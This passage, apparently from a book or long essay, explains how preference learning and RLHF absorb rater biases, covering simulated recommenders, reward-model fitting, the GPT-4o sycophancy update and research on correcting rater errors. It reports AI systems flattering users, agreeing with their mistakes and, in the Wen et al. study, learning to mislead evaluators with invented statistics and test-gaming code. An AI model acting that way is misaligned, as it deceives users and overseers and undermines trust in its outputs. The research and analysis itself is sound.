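All these remedies try to give a program better information about what people want. Gorman and Armstrong warn that the order in which a program learns things also matters. A program that has learned only a person's weaknesses can get their attention without giving them anything of value, whereas one that has learned what they want must offer some of it. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is better for a program to learn people's values directly than to learn their biases first and work out their values from behaviour.

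They illustrate this with a simulated video service, which picks one of 1,000 new videos for a user each day and succeeds if the user watches it to the end. Five features of each video concern what people enjoy, such as genre and story. Another five are tricks that hold attention, such as cliffhangers. If D is the distance between the video and the user's tastes, and E is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses, then

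probability of watching to the end = exp(−D² − E²)

value to the user = 10 − 100 × D²

A value of zero means the video is as good as whatever else the user would have done. Suppose one video has D² = 0.07 and E² = 0.70. The user has a 46% chance of finishing it and gains 3. Another has D² = 0.12 and E² = 0.14. The user has a 77% chance of finishing it but loses 2. A service that picks the video most likely to be finished will choose the second.

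The averages over 150 simulated users were similar. When a service had full information about users' tastes and weaknesses and chose videos to get completed views, users finished 77% of the videos and were left worse off by about 2.4 per video. When it used the same information to choose the video each user would most enjoy, users finished only 46% but gained about 3 per video.

Gorman and Armstrong also simulated services that started with knowledge of only people's weaknesses or only their tastes, and learned the rest from what people watched. The service that started with weaknesses did the most harm at first but improved as it learned people's tastes, while the one that started with tastes did the least harm at first but got worse as it learned their weaknesses.

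The simulation supports the warning about order, but gives less support to the idea that learning values first would make a service safe. The researchers assumed that tricks have no value to the user, and every service that optimised for completed views left its users worse off on average, whatever information it started with. The two services with full information differed only in their goal. If a service optimises for completed views, learning people's tastes first only delays the harm, because it also learns their weaknesses from the same viewing records.

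## People who rate chatbot answers: learning preferences from biased judgements

Companies that build chatbots usually show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. Raters have time to read both answers and no feed to scroll through, so their judgements should reflect considered preferences better than clicks do. But a judgement is still a choice, often a hurried one, and raters have biases of their own.

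### From comparisons to a chatbot

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, has three steps:

1. Raters compare pairs of answers and pick the better one in each.
2. Engineers fit a reward model, a program that scores answers, so that differences in score reproduce the raters' choices.
3. They train the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model replaces the raters in the third step because training needs scores for far more answers than people could read. The usual way to fit it assumes that raters are Boltzmann-rational, with the model's scores as the values and the same β, often 1, for every comparison. Under this assumption, all the raters' mistakes are random.

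Suppose a careful answer is worth 1.0 and a confident wrong one 0.5, but raters add 1.0 for confidence. They then compare 1.0 with 1.5, so with β at 1 they choose the wrong answer about 62% of the time. To reproduce that share with the same β, the reward model has to score the wrong answer 0.5 higher. Collecting a million comparisons instead of a thousand only makes the estimate of that gap more precise. Changing β, the overall noise setting, doesn't help either, because the fitted gap shrinks to 0.25 with β at 2 and grows to 1.0 with β at 0.5, but the wrong answer still scores higher. The donut-shop programs that assumed the wrong bias failed for the same reason.

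Training can then turn a modest bias into a near certainty, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show. In an idealised version of the third step, the trained chatbot gives each answer with a probability proportional to

(probability before training) × exp(s × score)

where s is the strength of the training. If the chatbot gave the wrong answer 30% of the time before training, it gives it 41% of the time when s is 1, 76% when s is 4 and 98% when s is 10. The raters preferred that answer only 62% of the time.

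Shapira and colleagues checked how often reward models score agreeing with a user's mistake above correcting it. They used questions in which the user suggests a false answer or challenges a correct one, and for each they generated 64 replies that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers had a chatbot write several replies and kept the one with the highest score, agreement with the user rose on those questions and fell on the others.

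### How strong the biases are

Sycophancy means agreeing with people or flattering them when they don't deserve it, and several studies have found that people reward it. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than other answers and trusted the sycophantic model more.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that people disliked being contradicted but didn't favour flattery. They gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four sets of instructions. On a test in which a simulated user kept pushing for a false answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the version with no special instructions 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. About 400 people then either discussed policy questions with one of the versions or got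 its comments on emails they had written. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they didn't rate the sycophantic versions above the ordinary one. The ordinary version already agreed with users most of the time, so there may have been little to gain from more agreement. The policy questions also had no correct answers, so participants may have disliked the accuracy-first version's manner rather than its accuracy.

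Most reward models learn from large collections of comparisons, where the bias towards agreement is smaller than these experiments might suggest. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how much the answers in three such collections agreed with the user. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user than the other answer did, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

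| Collection | Raters | All claims | False moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers imagining they had asked the question | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site that compares chatbots | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Raters' preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right, and rewarding agreement in those cases is correct. When the user was wrong, the result depended heavily on who was rating and what they had been asked to do. Raters therefore do not simply like flattery. Even so, a reward model trained on many cases where agreement was rightly preferred may learn to reward agreement in general.

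Raters' choices also vary with style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a popular training set. When only one answer was laid out as a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, 54.4% of the time. Those answers might also have been better in other ways, so the researchers rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while changing as little else as possible. On average, the exaggerated features had a slightly negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) but a positive one with a reward model's (+0.36). The models had learned a weak pattern in the training data and applied it much more strongly than people did.

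### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users talked to. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked like an improvement on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thought that user feedback had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because it sometimes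 favours agreeable answers.

OpenAI missed the problem before release partly because its checks also relied on users' approval. It tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The results of automated tests looked good too, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive response from users, and later called this "the wrong call". On Sunday 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

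OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users like the model. This is the company's account of its own mistake, and it does not specify how much of the change came from the thumbs signal. It is clearer that the trial failed because asking users whether they like a model is a poor way to find out whether it is too eager to please them.

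### Varying the assumed rationality

A single β cannot correct the raters' preference for confidence, but a different β for each vote can. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* sets it with the formula

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

D is the estimated probability that a rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. A second language model, the judge, estimates it from the question, both answers and the rater's choice. θ is the value of D around which a vote loses most of its influence, and k sets how sharply that happens. In the larger of the paper's two experiments, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. With these settings, a vote with a D of 0.2 gets a β of 0.998 and keeps nearly all its influence, while one with a D of 0.6 gets a β of 0.002 and has almost none.

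Suppose the judge assigns a D of 0.6 to every vote for the confident wrong answer and 0.2 to every vote for the careful one. The fit then almost ignores 62 votes in every 100 and counts the other 38 in full. The careful answer correctly moves ahead, but its lead is about 6.2, as if nearly everyone had preferred it, when the true difference is 0.5. So the method can correct the direction of a preference without recovering its size. It is also better understood as a way of weighting votes than as a description of raters, because β depends on the answer chosen and the probabilities of the two choices no longer add up to 1.

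The method requires little information about the individual rater, but it does require knowing which choice a biased person would make. In one variation, the researchers let β depend only on how likely the question was to provoke bias, regardless of which answer the rater had chosen. The trained model then gave the right answer 9.4% of the time, no better than the 9.9% with a fixed β. Lowering β equally for both choices changes the size of the gap between the two answers' inferred rewards, but not which answer has the higher reward.

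The researchers tested the method on questions designed to reveal biases such as anchoring, which is relying too heavily on the first piece of information. They generated the votes themselves rather than collecting them from human raters, with three votes for the biased answer to every one for the correct answer. On the larger set of questions, a small language model answered 42.4% correctly before training. After training on these votes, it answered 1.8% correctly with a fixed β and 67.6% with a varying one.

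The gain depended almost entirely on how well the judge spotted each bias. For the 21 biases that it spotted more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four that it spotted less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by at most one point. The researchers had also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the judge was systematically backwards, and reversed its verdicts there. Labelling examples is easy for a puzzle with a known solution and much harder for advice about a quarrel between friends. The researchers acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people chose risks paternalism, and defend doing so only for biases that psychologists have long studied.

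### Modelling limited attention

Some bad ratings come from raters who never noticed what was wrong with an answer. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes a rater's choice between two answers with the equation

log-odds of choosing the first = η + β × Δ

Here Δ is how much better the first answer is on full consideration, β is how much attention the rater gives that difference, and η is the effect of anything else on the rater's choice, such as confidence or neat formatting. All three can vary from pair to pair. If the first answer is the confident one from the earlier example, at least three explanations fit the 62% exactly.

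| Explanation | Δ | β | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| The confident answer is slightly better | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| It is much better, but raters barely notice | 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| It is worse, but raters like confidence | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Xing proved that comparisons alone cannot separate such explanations, no matter how many comparisons engineers collect or how they analyse them. A nearly even split is similarly ambiguous, because the answers may be about equally good, or one may contain a serious error that few raters spot. Even when engineers know how much attention raters pay, halving that attention roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to find out which answer is better.

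Uneven attention can produce a wrong ranking even when most raters judge each pair correctly. Suppose three answers, A, B and C, are worth 2, 1 and 0, and C's fault is obvious next to B but hard to see next to A. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. If they compare each pair 100 times, A wins 120 comparisons and B wins 128. When all pairs are compared equally often, the standard fit ranks answers by their total wins, so it puts B first.

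Xing looked for signs of this in 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena. If every model had a single underlying score, its results against two rivals would determine how those rivals fare against each other. About 4.2% of the variation in the models' results did not fit this pattern, compared with about 2.5% expected by chance. The excess is statistically clear but small, and it could arise because different people voted on different questions.

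The model requires more information about the rater than votes can provide, so Xing suggests recording how long each decision takes. In an existing experiment, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Their choices alone revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference. Decision times are harder to interpret for chatbot answers, because a rater who overlooks a hidden error may decide as quickly as one who sees an obvious one. Xing diagnoses a problem and gives a reason to collect better data, but did not train a chatbot, so any improvement is unmeasured.

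Another option is to direct raters' attention instead of estimating it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, tried this with a robot arm that learns how people want it to carry things. If earlier lessons left it unclear how far a cup of coffee should stay from people, the robot shows two movements that differ in that distance and asks the person to focus on it. In simulations, choosing questions this way beat a standard method by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. In a study with real users, both the choice of questions and the request to focus improved what the robot learned. A company could ask chatbot raters to check one factual claim before choosing between two answers, provided it already knew which claim was in doubt.

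### When better predictions make things worse

A reward model can go wrong by mispredicting the raters or by correctly predicting their mistakes. More accurate predictions fix the first kind of error. Bharadwaj and colleagues, for example, reduced conflicts between reward models and the majority of raters from 39.4% to 32.5% by adding training pairs in which the exaggerated answer lost. But in the example of the confident wrong answer, a reward model that predicts the votes perfectly will rank the answers wrongly.

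In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, and were paid more if they judged correctly. The table compares their judgements of the models' output before and after RLHF.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong outputs judged correct, before | After |
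|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, votes from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training made the outputs more convincing but barely more correct. The models invented statistics to support wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the few tests people tried.

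In the programming task, the reward that better predicted people's judgements was the worse one to train on. Wen and colleagues had noticed that people checked programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest ones. That reward correlated with people's judgements at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one person and another. Actual correctness correlated with them at only 0.49. Yet when the researchers rewarded actual correctness, the models' work improved and their errors misled people far less often. Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern with their simulated agents, where the method that best predicted behaviour was the worst at inferring what the agents wanted.

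The models in this experiment were small and are now old, and the evaluators worked under tight time limits. Stronger models might be more accurate to begin with, but their mistakes would also be harder to catch. Engineers who measure only how well a reward model predicts ratings cannot tell which kind of error they are removing.

### Principles, experts and time

A company can write principles for good answers and have a language model, instead of human raters, score answers against them. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for this approach, since a written rule need not favour agreement as raters do. A rule that gave no credit for confidence would correct the error in the earlier example, if the judging model could detect that the confident answer was wrong.

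Principles can also introduce biases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that were likely to make a judging model favour sycophantic answers. They then trained a small chatbot on scoring instructions that either emphasised or played down each value. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points, a modest effect given how the values were chosen. Language models also have their own biases as judges. In the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, they chose the flattering version of an answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people were evenly split.

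Expert raters should help when the problem is a lack of knowledge. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compares expert and non-expert ratings of the same answers and suggests that non-experts may follow simpler rules of thumb. But experts can also disagree with each other. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used a shared scoring guide to rate 360 chatbot responses about mental health. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.40 is the usual minimum for acceptable agreement. The differences were systematic, because each psychiatrist had a coherent but different view of good care. Averaging their scores could therefore produce a compromise that none of them would endorse.

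Some research also supports giving raters more time. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that people who judge an answer immediately rely on obvious qualities such as fluency and miss consequences that become clear only after someone acts on the advice. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), nine people talked through their reasons with a program for about 18 minutes before judging moral dilemmas. A reward model based on those conversations predicted their judgements with 65% accuracy, compared with 53% for a baseline. Nine people are too few for firm conclusions, and 18 minutes per person is a lot of time when a company needs many thousands of ratings.

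More time helps raters most when there is a correct answer or a settled preference to find. The correct answers in the passage-reading task came from people who had no time limit. On other questions, a rater may have no settled preference. In experiments reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), raters did not notice when researchers swapped their recorded preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often make up an opinion on the spot because the task requires one. When they removed the least consistent raters from their analysis, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

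Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking raters the same question again, in different words or at a later date, and giving less weight to those whose answers change. That would remove much of the guesswork, but a rater who always adds a point for confidence would still pass this check. Looking up the facts would expose that rater's mistake about the boiling point of water, but it would not settle how bluntly a chatbot should contradict someone who has just lost their job. Raters may each answer that question the same way every time and still disagree with one another.
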